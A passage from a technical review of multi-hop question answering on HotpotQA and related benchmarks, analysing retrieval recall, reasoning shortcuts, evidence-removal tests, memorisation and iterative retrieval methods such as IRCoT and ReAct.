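Real searches don't follow this calculation, because the two paragraphs are rarely equally easy to find. A single search for the Mother Love Bone question, for example, can't use Andrew Wood's name. If a retriever finds the first paragraph for 95% of such questions and the second for 40%, its average recall is 67.5%, but it can find both for at most 40%.

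The two results aren't independent either. A question that names both articles makes both easy to find, and a vague question can make both hard to find, so the successes tend to occur together. In *UNREAL*, Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues (2026) report that one of their retrievers has an average recall of 81.3% on HotpotQA and a complete-evidence recall of 72.9%. If each question has two gold passages and finding one were independent of finding the other, complete-evidence recall would be at most about 66%.

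*Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) measures how well an embedding model separates each of the two gold paragraphs from irrelevant ones on 543 HotpotQA bridge questions. The score is the probability that the gold paragraph ranks above a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.927 for the paragraph about the bridge, which lacks the answer, and 0.796 for the paragraph that contains the answer. On comparison questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, another benchmark built from pairs of articles, the difference was only 0.002. In that experiment, at least, the answer paragraph's disadvantage disappeared when the question named both entities.

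The *SQuTR* results have the same pattern. They include mean reciprocal rank, the average over all questions of a score that is 1 if the first relevant passage is ranked first, 1/2 if it is ranked second, and so on.

| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, typed queries | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean reciprocal rank in the top ten | 0.596 | 0.895 |
| Average recall in the top ten | 0.852 | 0.764 |

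The first relevant passage usually ranks much higher on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions, no doubt partly because HotpotQA's writers had to use complete names. But the retriever misses almost a quarter of the paragraphs that HotpotQA requires. A mean reciprocal rank of 0.895 means that at least 89.5% of the questions had a gold paragraph in the top ten. Each question has two gold paragraphs, so the share of questions with at least one in the top ten and the share with both must add up to twice the average recall, or 152.8%. Since the first share is between 89.5% and 100%, the retriever found both paragraphs for between 52.8% and 63.3% of the questions.

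In the same tests, BM25's average recall was 65.3% on HotpotQA and 47.3% on Natural Questions. A single search can therefore have higher average recall on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions and still fail to find all the evidence for many HotpotQA questions.

### What one search found in 2018

Yang and colleagues measured how well their tf-idf search did in the full-wiki setting.

| Retrieval score | Development set | Test set |
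|---|---:|---:|
| Mean average precision | 43.93 | 43.21 |
| Mean rank of gold paragraphs | 314.71 | 314.05 |
| Hits@2 | 39.43 | 38.67 |
| Hits@10 | 56.06 | 55.88 |

Neither the paper nor its appendix defines Hits@10. It most likely means the average share of gold paragraphs in the top ten, because the stricter reading, which counts only questions with both gold paragraphs in the results, is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If both gold paragraphs had been in the top two for 39.43% of the development questions, those questions alone would contribute 39.43 of the 43.93 points of mean average precision. The remaining 61% of questions would then average about 7 points each, although a question with just one gold paragraph ranked first scores at least 50. On the likelier reading, the search found both paragraphs for between 12% and 56% of the questions, so at least 44% lacked complete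 evidence.

The effect on answers depended heavily on the type of question.

| Development set, 2018 baseline | Bridge EM | Bridge F1 | Comparison EM | Comparison F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Distractor setting | 43.41 | 59.09 | 48.55 | 55.05 |
| Full-wiki setting | 19.76 | 30.42 | 43.87 | 50.70 |

F1 fell by almost 29 points on bridge questions and by a little over 4 on comparison questions. The overall averages imply that about one in five development questions is a comparison question, so bridge questions account for roughly 96% of the overall drop. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that comparison questions usually name both entities.

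One query can retrieve two articles because the retriever scores each passage separately. For the question about the composers Verdi and Thomas, word matching scores each man's article higher for containing his name, and neither article has to match the whole question. A dense retriever also receives both names, though it has to fit them into its representation of the question.

*StratRAG* (2026), a dataset for testing multi-hop retrieval, suggests a different reason why comparison questions are easier than bridge questions, which is that words such as "older" and "larger" also occur in the titles of the gold documents. Few Wikipedia titles contain such words, so the entity names that the questions share with the titles are a likelier reason. A retriever that combined word matching with embeddings had a recall of 0.88 in the top two results on comparison questions and 0.67 on bridge questions,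 but the comparison score is rough because it comes from only 17 questions.

Results in *Regime-Conditional Retrieval* (2026) support the explanation based on names. For 2WikiMultiHopQA, the paper compares the original question with text about the bridge as queries for the second passage. The score is again the probability of ranking the right passage above a wrong one. On comparison questions, the original question scored 0.65 higher. On the two types of question that hide the second entity, the bridge text scored 0.11 and 0.12 higher. A new query therefore helps with some two-article questions and hurts retrieval for others.

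The small drop on comparison questions doesn't prove that the 2018 search found both articles needed to answer them. Many of these questions have only two plausible answers, either "yes" and "no" or the names of the two things compared, so guessing would be right about half the time. The baseline's F1 was only 55.05 even with both gold paragraphs supplied, so a poor search could not lower it much.

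### Two paragraphs with today's retrievers

Current retrievers find complete evidence more often, but the results vary with the retriever and the collection. In *Association Is Not Similarity*, one query to the embedding model BGE-large put both gold passages in the top five for 68% of HotpotQA's 7,405 development questions. Kinderman and colleagues searched 21 million passages cut from whole Wikipedia articles, so more passages could outrank the gold ones. The best existing system they tested found all the evidence in its top ten for 49.1% of HotpotQA questions, even though it reordered its results with a second model.

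The paper's own retriever, UNREAL, raised this to 73.2%. It uses the internal states of a large language model to represent both the query and the passages. It isn't strictly a single-search system, because the model reads the top five BM25 results before it forms its query. In a version built on a 30-billion-parameter model, removing those results lowered complete recall on HotpotQA from 72.9% to 56.7%. Average recall fell by 10 points on HotpotQA, but only from 54.4% to 50.2% on SQuAD, where one paragraph is enough. The BM25 results may help simply by giving the model more relevant text, but they can also supply names that the question leaves out.

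Better retrieval also led to better answers. The same 30-billion-parameter model, answering from five passages, scored 43.3% exact match on HotpotQA with the best existing retrievers and 52.6% with UNREAL. Giving the model only the gold passages raised its score to 64.3%. It also got 28.5% right with no passages, so some of its correct answers in every condition may have come from memory.

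## Tests that take evidence away

Retrieval scores that require both gold paragraphs matter only if the questions need both. Yang and colleagues read development and test questions and estimated that 6% needed just one. Other researchers have since withheld part of the evidence to see whether models and people could still answer.

### Reading one paragraph at a time

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that cannot combine information from different paragraphs. It gives BERT the question with each of the ten paragraphs from the distractor setting separately. For each paragraph, BERT returns a candidate answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to lack the answer. The model then submits the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest score.

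Although the model couldn't combine paragraphs, it reached an answer F1 of 67.08 on the development set, almost nine points above the 2018 baseline. The best competing system in March 2019, which could in principle combine them, scored 69.76 on the test set, less than three points higher.

The researchers then ran a similar test on graduate students in language processing. One group answered 200 bridge questions with all ten paragraphs and scored 87.37 F1. Another group answered the same questions without the gold paragraph that didn't contain the answer, and scored 82.06. Min and colleagues describe this as solving over 80% of the questions, although F1 includes partial credit. The result shows that people can often skip the first hop, but not that either gold paragraph would be enough. Some students may also have known the missing fact or guessed between two or three plausible answers.

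### Why one paragraph is often enough

To find out what made this possible, Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, taking the ten supplied paragraphs into account.

| What a reader needs | Share | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Both gold paragraphs | 27% | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology |
| One, because the distractors are weak | 35% | The government position of the actress who played Corliss Archer |
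| One, because part of the question is redundant | 26% | The founder of Kaiser Ventures, an industrialist called the father of modern American shipbuilding |
| One, because the question has a single step | 8% | The release date of an album by the band Poison |
| Unclear, because the reference answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4% | |

When distractors are weak, a reader can mostly find the answer by its type. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a reserve in the Congo was established to protect. One gold paragraph says the reserve protects bonobos, and the other says people used to call the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee. The eight distractors are about other nature reserves, islands and a French commune. Only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can go straight to it and ignore the reserve. Min and colleagues also cut every question to five words, starting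 from the question word, which in this case leaves "What is the former name". Their model's F1 fell only from 67.08 to 52.13.

The Kaiser Ventures question contains redundant facts. The company had one founder, so even with better distractors, nobody would need to check who was the father of modern American shipbuilding.

The 8% share of single-step bridge questions is close to the 6% Yang and colleagues reported for all questions. The two groups disagree mainly about what to count. Yang and colleagues counted the facts a question connects, while Min and colleagues also considered how many of those facts a reader could skip.

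Comparison questions were harder to answer from one paragraph. Min and colleagues used a set of rules to classify 45% of them as needing both paragraphs, such as the question of whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. Their model did about as well as guessing on these. For another 36%, whether one paragraph is enough depends on the facts. For instance, a reader asked whether *Hot Rod* and a second title are both magazines can answer "no" without looking up the second if *Hot Rod* is not a magazine. Only 17% clearly needed just one paragraph.

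Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found a shortcut in 26 of 50 bridge questions. One asks what footballer Kasper Schmeichel's father was voted by the IFFHS, a football statistics organization, in 1992. A reader can search the paragraphs for "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992" and find "World's Best Goalkeeper" without learning who the father is. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering* (2023) counted such cases automatically by looking for words from the question within five words of the answer. This narrower rule flagged 151 of 715 bridge questions in HotpotQA (21%), but 1% of bridge questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA.

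### Stronger distractors

Min and colleagues tried to fix the weak distractors. For each question, they took the 50 paragraphs that tf-idf ranked highest and used their model to pick the eight most likely to contain the answer. The model's F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84, but recovered to 60.10 when they retrained it on distractors chosen in the same way. Limiting the distractors to the same type of subject as the gold paragraphs, such as people, lowered the original model's F1 to 40.73, and retraining raised it to 58.42. The retrained model still read each paragraph separately, so it must have learned to use other cues.

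Jiang and Bansal wrote false documents instead. They copied the paragraph with the answer and replaced the answer with something similar, so "World's Best Goalkeeper" became "World's Best Defender". They also replaced the paragraph's title and any mention of the other gold article's title with unrelated ones, so the copy was no longer about Kasper's father and didn't contradict the real answer. Matching words now leads to two candidate answers, and a reader who has identified Peter Schmeichel can rule out the false one.

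With these documents among the ten, exact match for a model like the 2018 baseline fell from 42.32 to 26.67. Training on similar documents raised it to 37.65. The score of a version that also learned to mark supporting facts fell less, from 43.12 to 34.00, and reached 44.65 after training on the false documents. Learning to identify the evidence for both steps apparently made the model harder to mislead.

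Language models may need a different test. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) points out that Jiang and Bansal's false paragraphs share no named entities with the other paragraphs, a subtle cue that a large model might pick up on. Its own distractors form complete chains of reasoning that lead to a wrong answer.

### Removing one paragraph, then the other

*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much of a model's original score came from shortcuts, which the drop in score with harder distractors doesn't measure. "DiRe" is short for disconnected reasoning, which means handling each supporting fact without using the other. In the paper's example, the question asks which country became independent when the Cold War began. A reader should find the year 1947 in one paragraph and use it to choose India from another.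 A model can skip the year and pick the only paragraph that mentions a country becoming independent.

The researchers ran a model twice on each question, leaving out a different gold paragraph each time, and kept the answer the model was more confident in. If that answer was right, they attributed the model's success on the full question to disconnected reasoning, since neither run had both facts. XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored an answer F1 of 71.9 with all ten paragraphs. Only 17.5 of those points depended on having both gold paragraphs together, roughly as many as for the 2018 baseline. XLNet's gain over the baseline therefore came mostly from questions it could answer without combining the paragraphs.

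The 17.5 points probably understate how much XLNet combined facts. As Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge, the test penalizes a model that has already learned the missing fact and correctly connects it to the one in the remaining paragraph. Removing a paragraph also shows only whether a model needs it, so the test can miss a model that uses both paragraphs when it has them but can answer with one.

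Tao, Yuan and colleagues ran a similar test in *REALHOP* (2026) on three current models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max). For HotpotQA, they deleted the supporting sentences from one of the two articles at a time. As a control, they deleted a similar amount of irrelevant text. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Question set | Accuracy with all evidence | With irrelevant text removed | With one support removed | Removals that stopped a correct answer |
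|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HotpotQA | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% | 16.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% | 17.0% |
| MuSiQue | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% | 27.4% |
| HotpotQA with plausible false chains | 87.8% | 86.4% | 44.8% | 48.9% |

When the models had answered a HotpotQA question correctly, they still did so after five out of six removals of evidence. The false chains in the last row did little harm while the evidence was complete, but with them present, removing part of the evidence lowered accuracy far more. Without the false chains, the models had evidently been choosing whatever plausible answer was left when evidence was missing. The four rows use different questions, so small differences between them mean little.

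Tao and colleagues also rebuilt MuSiQue, a benchmark designed to block shortcuts, with invented people and places. On 73 of its questions, removing a piece of supporting evidence eliminated 23.3% of correct answers in the original version. That share rose to 57.9% with invented names and rewritten evidence, and to 91.3% when complete false chains were also added. Memory and weak distractors both seem to have helped the models. Their accuracy with all the evidence was still 82.8% in the hardest version, so these models can combine facts when they have to. None of the three is a small language model, and a model with less knowledge may depend more on the text.

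Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer ...*, left the evidence in place and tested each step separately. They split 1,000 bridge questions into two sub-questions each and gave them to three systems from 2019. One question asks what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a movie in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York detective. One system correctly answered 1999, but when asked only which movie it was, it answered *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*.

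Depending on the system, 49.8% to 60.4% of the correctly answered questions had at least one sub-question that the system got wrong. Exact match exaggerates this share because it rejects answers such as "City of Angels" for leaving out the word "film". Tang and colleagues' counts with a looser standard give a share of about 38% to 49%. The most common pattern was to miss the first sub-question and get the second right, as expected if the systems were skipping the bridge. But the systems had trained on long, two-part questions, so they may also have missed short ones because the format was unfamiliar.

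### How MuSiQue blocks shortcuts

HotpotQA's workers wrote two-hop questions directly. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built *MuSiQue* from single-hop questions in five existing datasets, including SQuAD and Natural Questions. They joined two questions if the second mentioned the answer to the first. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

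The questions were meant to give a model no advantage from skipping a step. Suppose a model gets any single step right 80% of the time. If it takes both steps of a two-step question, it will be right about $0.8^2$, or 64%, of the time. If it can answer the second step correctly 70% of the time without the result of the first, it does better by skipping the first. In general, a model that gets each of $k$ steps right with probability $p$ does better by taking them all only if its chance of answering the last step alone is below $p^k$.

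The researchers therefore blanked out the bridge entity in each second question and had trained models try to answer it from the right paragraph and nine distractors. They dropped the question if the models did too well, which left only 26.5% of the second questions. They also dropped first questions that models could answer without any text, which left 74.5% of the first questions.

Two further steps made guessing and memorizing harder. The training set shares no single-hop question, answer or supporting paragraph with the development or test set. Each question also comes with 20 paragraphs. The distractors among them are gold paragraphs for other single-hop questions, so they don't stand out as irrelevant. Crowd workers then rewrote the combined questions in natural English, which produced 24,814 questions with two to four hops.

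| Answer F1 | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model that reads only the question | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Score achievable by disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

The models trained on about 20,000 questions from each benchmark. People scored 6.5 points lower on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA, while the one-paragraph model scored almost 33 points lower, so MuSiQue's greater general difficulty doesn't fully explain the model's drop. The one-paragraph model would have scored 59.2 on MuSiQue without the filter for skipped steps, and 85.1 with an ordinary random split between training and test questions.

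The design reduces shortcuts but doesn't eliminate them. The best model that could combine paragraphs scored 49.8, and the one-paragraph model scored almost two-thirds of that. The filter also removed only the shortcuts that models from around 2020 could use, which may help explain why the current models in Tao and colleagues' tests still answered correctly after most removals of evidence on MuSiQue too.

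### Answering without any documents

In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed all the documents from the LongBench versions of the benchmarks. LongBench is a collection of tests with long texts.

| Exact match | HotpotQA, no documents | HotpotQA, with documents | MuSiQue, no documents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26% | 60% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28% | 64% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 64% | 12% |
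| GPT-4o | 41% | 69% | 27% |

So small models can answer more than a quarter of these HotpotQA questions correctly without any documents. Some of this is guessing, since an older and much weaker model in the MuSiQue experiments, which saw only the questions, reached an F1 of 19.6 on HotpotQA after training on them. Knowledge matters more for the strongest models. GPT-4o was 13 points ahead of Qwen3-8B without documents but only 5 points ahead with them.

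Fang and colleagues call these results knowledge leakage and suspect that the benchmarks were in the models' training data. They may be right, but correct answers don't prove it. HotpotQA's facts come from Wikipedia, which language models commonly train on, so a model can know them without having seen the questions. If a model reproduced errors in the reference answers, that would be stronger evidence that it had seen the benchmark.

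In another test, the researchers rewrote the questions to contradict the originals and left the documents unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B still gave the original answer 29% of the time, Qwen3-8B 19% and GPT-4o 18%. The models may have recalled that answer, or they may have taken it from the documents, which still contained it, without accounting for the change in the question. Rewording the questions without changing their meaning lowered the scores of seven models by 3 to 12 points and raised those of two others. Together, the tests show that models have already learned many of the answers, but they don't show how the models learned them.

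### Knowing both facts and missing the answer

A model can also know both facts and still miss the two-hop question. Ofir Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap in 2022. It is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong among those whose two sub-questions it gets right:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\text{both sub-questions right, two-hop question wrong}}{\text{both sub-questions right}}$$

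If a model answers both sub-questions correctly for 100 two-hop questions but misses 40 of the two-hop questions, the gap is 40%.

Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models, and *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites their work as evidence that making a model larger doesn't by itself close the gap. Later models show some improvement with size. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) found that the gap fell from 72% for the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% for the one with 405 billion, and from 74% for OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters to 49% with 32 billion. The gains became smaller as the models grew, and Llama 3 didn't improve between 70 billion and 405 billion.

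Their tasks were much simpler than HotpotQA questions. Two were factual, such as going from a book to its author's birth year. The other two were adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, and translating the opposite of a word into Spanish. The models had to answer immediately, without writing down the intermediate result. The gap was smaller for models trained to reason before answering. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model from the same period, and 41% for DeepSeek's ordinary model and 31% for its reasoning model.

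Small models from 2025 still have the problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains. They answered nearly every sub-question correctly but, in one wording, only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. A typical mistake was to give the bridge as the answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. Twenty chains are too few for a precise estimate, but the result fits other evidence that the second hop is harder. According to *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, larger models show clearer internal signs of having worked out the bridge but barely improve on the second hop.

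How often a model has seen the facts together may also matter. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) used invented facts about 100,000 people and asked questions such as when someone's friend was born. The models nearly always failed these questions for people held out of the two-hop training, even when they could name the friend and give the friend's birthday.

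The gap seems to be smaller when a model is given the text. Tang and colleagues' looser counts imply that their three systems missed only 8% to 10% of the full questions whose sub-questions they got right. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports such failures at rates of up to 18% in its two-hop tests. The models and questions differ too much for a direct comparison. A system that searches repeatedly usually has to name the bridge entity in its second query, which splits one two-hop question into two simpler ones. Part of any benefit from a second search may come from this split rather than from the documents the search finds.

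### Why a search still needs the second article

Most of these shortcuts work only because the system already has the paragraph with the answer. For the question about the actress who played Corliss Archer, a reader given ten paragraphs can look for an actress with a government position. Wikipedia has many such actresses, and a search system has to find Shirley Temple's article in particular. Search is also hard for the bonobo question, which never mentions bonobos. Min and colleagues' tf-idf search failed to find the paragraph about them.

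Their one-paragraph model had an F1 of 38.40 in the full-wiki setting with ten retrieved paragraphs and 39.12 with 500. Adding the two gold paragraphs to the 500 raised it to 53.12. This 14-point gain came from evidence that a single search had missed even with 500 results. It also shows that finding the second article matters even for a reader that takes shortcuts, since this model can't combine paragraphs. *Generating Followup Questions for Interpretable Multi-hop Question Answering* (2020) likewise argues that some kind of follow-up search should be essential for the most difficult multi-hop questions.

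This defense doesn't cover every question. A search for Kaiser Ventures may well find its founder directly, and single-step questions remain single-step in any collection. Questions of these two kinds make up 34% of Min and colleagues' bridge questions. Another 27% need both paragraphs even when the system is given only ten, and the 35% with weak distractors may need both once the system has to search all of Wikipedia. Bridge questions are about 79% of the development set, so roughly 21% to 49% of all its questions are bridge questions that need two articles. The range is rough because it is based on a sample of 100.

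### What a HotpotQA score can support

A high answer score in the distractor setting shows that a model can find the right answer in ten paragraphs, but it isn't good evidence that the model combined two of them. MuSiQue is a better test of whether a model combines paragraphs, especially with a control that removes evidence.

HotpotQA is more useful for comparing one search with several if the model, corpus and questions stay the same. Questions that the model answers from memory will mostly be right under both methods, so they raise both scores and make the difference look smaller. If a model gets 28% of the questions right from memory whatever the search returns, a gain of 5 points overall is a gain of about 7 points on the other 72%. In practice the correction is less exact, because irrelevant passages can lead a model to answer wrongly when it would have been right without them, and a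 model that fails without documents may have learned one of the two facts in training and need to find only the other.

Comparisons between models are harder to interpret. A larger model may score higher because it searches better, reads better or already knows more. Reporting each model's score without documents helps, but because of the compositionality gap, this score can miss facts the model knows but fails to combine.

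Flawed questions also make absolute scores harder to interpret. Vendrow and colleagues sampled 250 questions from each of three reading benchmarks, including HotpotQA. In each sample, they discarded at least 41 questions as poorly written but found no more than six whose listed answer was wrong. A gap of a few points between two models could therefore come from how they answer ambiguous questions.

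## Methods that search more than once

Increasing the number of results from a single search from ten to 500 barely helped Min and colleagues' one-paragraph model. Iterative retrieval instead searches more than once, using what earlier searches found to change the query.

Most systems of this kind run the same loop. Let $q$ be the question and $C_t$ the text collected after $t$ searches, with $C_0$ empty. Step $t$ is then

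$$u_t = G(q, C_{t-1}),\qquad C_t = C_{t-1}\cup \text{Search}(u_t)$$

Here $G$ produces the query $u_t$, and Search returns the top few passages for it. A stopping rule ends the loop, and a model called the reader answers the question using the collected text. In direct retrieval, $G$ returns the question unchanged and the loop ends after one step. Systems differ mainly in what they use for $G$ and how they decide to stop.

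### Copying the next query from the text

After their experiment with ideal queries, Qi and colleagues built a working system, GoldEn Retriever. In their leading example, the question is which novel by the author of *Armada* Steven Spielberg will turn into a film. The system first searches for *Armada*, finds the name of its author, Ernest Cline, in the article on that novel, and then searches for his name.

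The researchers treated query writing as reading comprehension. They took the neural network that marks answers in DrQA and trained it to mark a query instead. One copy picks words from the question, and another picks words from the question and the first five search results. The researchers made the training examples without new annotation. For each step, they looked for phrases, such as Cline's name, that appeared in both the text collected so far and the next gold paragraph. They tried several of these phrases as queries and kept the one that best retrieved that paragraph.

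GoldEn Retriever always searches twice and keeps five paragraphs from each search. All three systems in the table therefore give ten paragraphs to the same reader.

| HotpotQA development set | Both gold paragraphs found | Answer F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| One query, 2018 tf-idf search | 28.2% | 36.34 |
| One query, BM25 with extra weight for titles | 36.9% | 38.19 |
| Two queries, GoldEn Retriever | 61.0% | 49.79 |

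The first row also shows how often the 2018 search found complete evidence, which Yang and colleagues' own figures had only narrowed to between 12% and 56%. On the full-wiki test set, GoldEn Retriever reached an F1 of 48.58, about 14 points above the 2018 baseline, but systems that used BERT soon scored higher.

Most of its remaining search errors came from the second query. Replacing the first query with the ideal one raised F1 on the development set from 49.8 to 52.5, and replacing both raised it to 62.3. The second query is harder to choose because the system has more text to pick it from. For a question about the population of the city that contains Yau Ma Tei North, the system found the right article but then copied "Yau Tsim Mong District of Hong Kong" as its second query, when the useful query was just "Hong Kong".

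### Searching with the first passage attached

The next query can be a vector instead of text. *Answering Complex Open-Domain Questions with Multi-Hop Dense Retrieval* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2020) extended DPR, the dense retriever, to two searches. The first works as before, with the question encoded as a vector. For the second, the system joins the question to a passage it has found, encodes the combined text as a new vector and searches the same index. The encoder learns from examples which parts of the first passage matter for the next search, so no step picks out the bridge entity explicitly.

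The system scores a pair of passages by how well the first fits the question and how well the second fits the question and first passage together:

$$P(p_1,p_2\mid q)=P(p_1\mid q)\,P(p_2\mid q,p_1)$$

Xiong and colleagues' system finds good pairs by beam search, which keeps several candidates for the first passage and searches for a second passage from each. Suppose a misleading first passage has a probability of 0.5 and the right one 0.3. If their best second passages have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6, multiplying gives the pairs scores of 0.05 and 0.18, so the right pair ranks higher. A system that kept only the top first passage would have missed the right pair. In practice, the system adds the two dot products, which avoids computing probabilities over five million passages.

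Its top pair consisted of both gold paragraphs for 65.9% of the development questions, compared with 25.2% for the top two results of a single DPR search. With 20 passages, the figures were 80.2% and 52.1%. When the researchers ignored the order of the passages in training, the 65.9% fell to 17.6%, which is worse than a single search.

Combined with a strong reader, Xiong and colleagues' system reached an exact match of 62.3% and an F1 of 75.3 on the full-wiki test set, the best published result in 2020. Several competitors found the second article by following Wikipedia's hyperlinks. This works unusually well on HotpotQA because Yang and colleagues used hyperlinks to choose most of the article pairs. Xiong and colleagues' system didn't need links at search time, so its results are better evidence of how well multi-hop search would work on collections without links.

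They also read 50 bridge questions for which the system still ranked a wrong pair of paragraphs first after a second model had reordered its results. In half of them, the supposedly wrong pair was also valid evidence, so retrieval scores that accept only the gold paragraphs understate what the better systems find. Many of the other errors came from dense retrieval's weakness at matching exact wording.

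### Planning all the queries before searching

Another approach is to split the question into sub-questions and search for each one. In *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Ammann, Golde and Akbik (2025) had a language model write the sub-questions before any search. Their system searches with the original question and every sub-question, merges the results and keeps the best ten passages. In one version, a reranker (a model that reads the question and a passage together) chooses which passages to keep.

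This suits comparison questions. To find out whether Mars or Venus has more moons, a system can search for each planet's number of moons, and neither query depends on the other's result. But a bridge question usually leaves out the name that the second query needs. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Mick Carter is the landlord of a public house located at what address?" The pub is The Queen Victoria, from the British soap opera *EastEnders*. The table shows how a plan that people wrote in advance and a loop would each handle this question, assuming that the first search succeeds in both.

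| | Plan written in advance | Interleaved loop |
|---|---|---|
| First query | What is the public house that Mick Carter is the landlord of? | The original question |
| Useful result | An article that names The Queen Victoria | The same article |
| Second query | What is the address that #1 is located at? | What is the address of The Queen Victoria pub? |
| Likely result | Unrelated passages about addresses | The pub's own article |

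The plan has the right structure, but "#1" stands for an answer not yet found, so a search engine can't use it. A system could wait for the first answer and fill in the name, but its second query would then depend on the first result, which makes it a loop again. A language model might also supply the pub's name from memory when it writes the plan. If it names the wrong pub, the second search will look for that pub's address instead.

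Xiong and colleagues found that splitting questions into sub-questions gave no advantage over their own retriever, even when the correct intermediate answer was supplied. They took 100 bridge questions that people had already split and inserted the intermediate answer into each second sub-question. Two ordinary DPR searches with these sub-questions put both gold paragraphs in the top 20 for 67.6% of questions. Their own retriever, which wasn't given the intermediate answer, did so for 70.6%. They suspect that splitting a question removes details from one half that would help with the other. Earlier work had found that splitting did help searches based on word matching, so the result may apply only to dense retrieval.

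Ammann and colleagues' results on HotpotQA fit the idea that planning alone has limited value. With Qwen2.5-32B as the reader, one search gave an F1 of 31.3. Adding sub-questions alone raised it to 32.3, adding a reranker alone raised it to 32.9, and adding both raised it to 35.0. The model also planned poorly. The prompt allowed up to five sub-questions, and the model wrote five for 98.6% of the questions, although about two-thirds of the questions have only two supporting facts. The reranker may have helped mainly by removing passages that the unnecessary searches retrieved.

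### Using each sentence of reasoning as a query

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, used sentences from a language model's reasoning as search queries. Their method, IRCoT, uses chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. For example, one question asks in what country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured. IRCoT first searches with the question, and the model reads the results and writes that Mack Rides manufactured Lost Gravity. IRCoT then searches with that sentence, which can retrieve text about the company. The model next writes that Mack Rides is German, which answers the question.

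If the model writes several sentences at once, the system keeps only the first and searches again before the reasoning continues. The loop ends when a sentence contains the words "answer is", or after eight steps. The system collects at most 15 paragraphs, and the same model then answers from them in a separate prompt. Trivedi and colleagues set the same limit for the single-search baseline, so IRCoT's advantage didn't come from a larger limit.

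| Answer F1 on 500 HotpotQA questions | No documents | One search | IRCoT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 47.5 | 53.6 | 60.7 |
| Flan-T5-XXL, 11 billion parameters | 25.3 | 49.7 | 59.1 |

Recall of the gold paragraphs rose by 11.3 points with GPT-3 and by 7.9 with Flan-T5-XXL. Both models are long out of date, but the difference between them is still instructive. GPT-3 was 22 points ahead without documents, 4 ahead with one search and under 2 ahead with IRCoT, so most of its advantage on these questions evidently came from what it had memorized.

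The researchers also tried smaller versions of Flan-T5, with 3 billion, 0.7 billion and 0.2 billion parameters. IRCoT found more of the gold paragraphs than a single search at every size. It also improved the answers of the two larger models, and the 3-billion-parameter model using IRCoT scored higher than GPT-3 using one search. The smallest model's sentences improved the search, but it couldn't turn the additional evidence into better answers. Writing a useful query may therefore take less ability than combining the facts, since a sentence only has to contain the right name to work as a query.

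IRCoT's main cost is that it calls the language model once for every sentence of reasoning and then again for the answer.

### Search agents

IRCoT searches after every sentence, whether or not the model needs more information. In a search agent, the language model chooses when to search. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out the pattern that many later agents follow. The model writes a thought, such as what it still has to find out, and then an action. The system carries out the action and adds the result to the text as an observation, and the cycle repeats. For HotpotQA, the actions were opening a Wikipedia page by name, looking for a phrase on that page, and finishing with an answer.

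Google's PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, got 27.4% of HotpotQA questions right with ReAct and 29.4% with chain-of-thought reasoning and no search. ReAct did worse partly because its search tool was deliberately weak. The tool returned the first five sentences of a page if the model gave the page's name, and otherwise a list of similar names. The best result, 35.1%, came from a system that tried ReAct first and answered from memory if ReAct hadn't produced an answer within seven steps. Without further training, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters did worse with ReAct than with any of the three other prompting methods tested. After training on 3,000 successful runs, they did best with ReAct.

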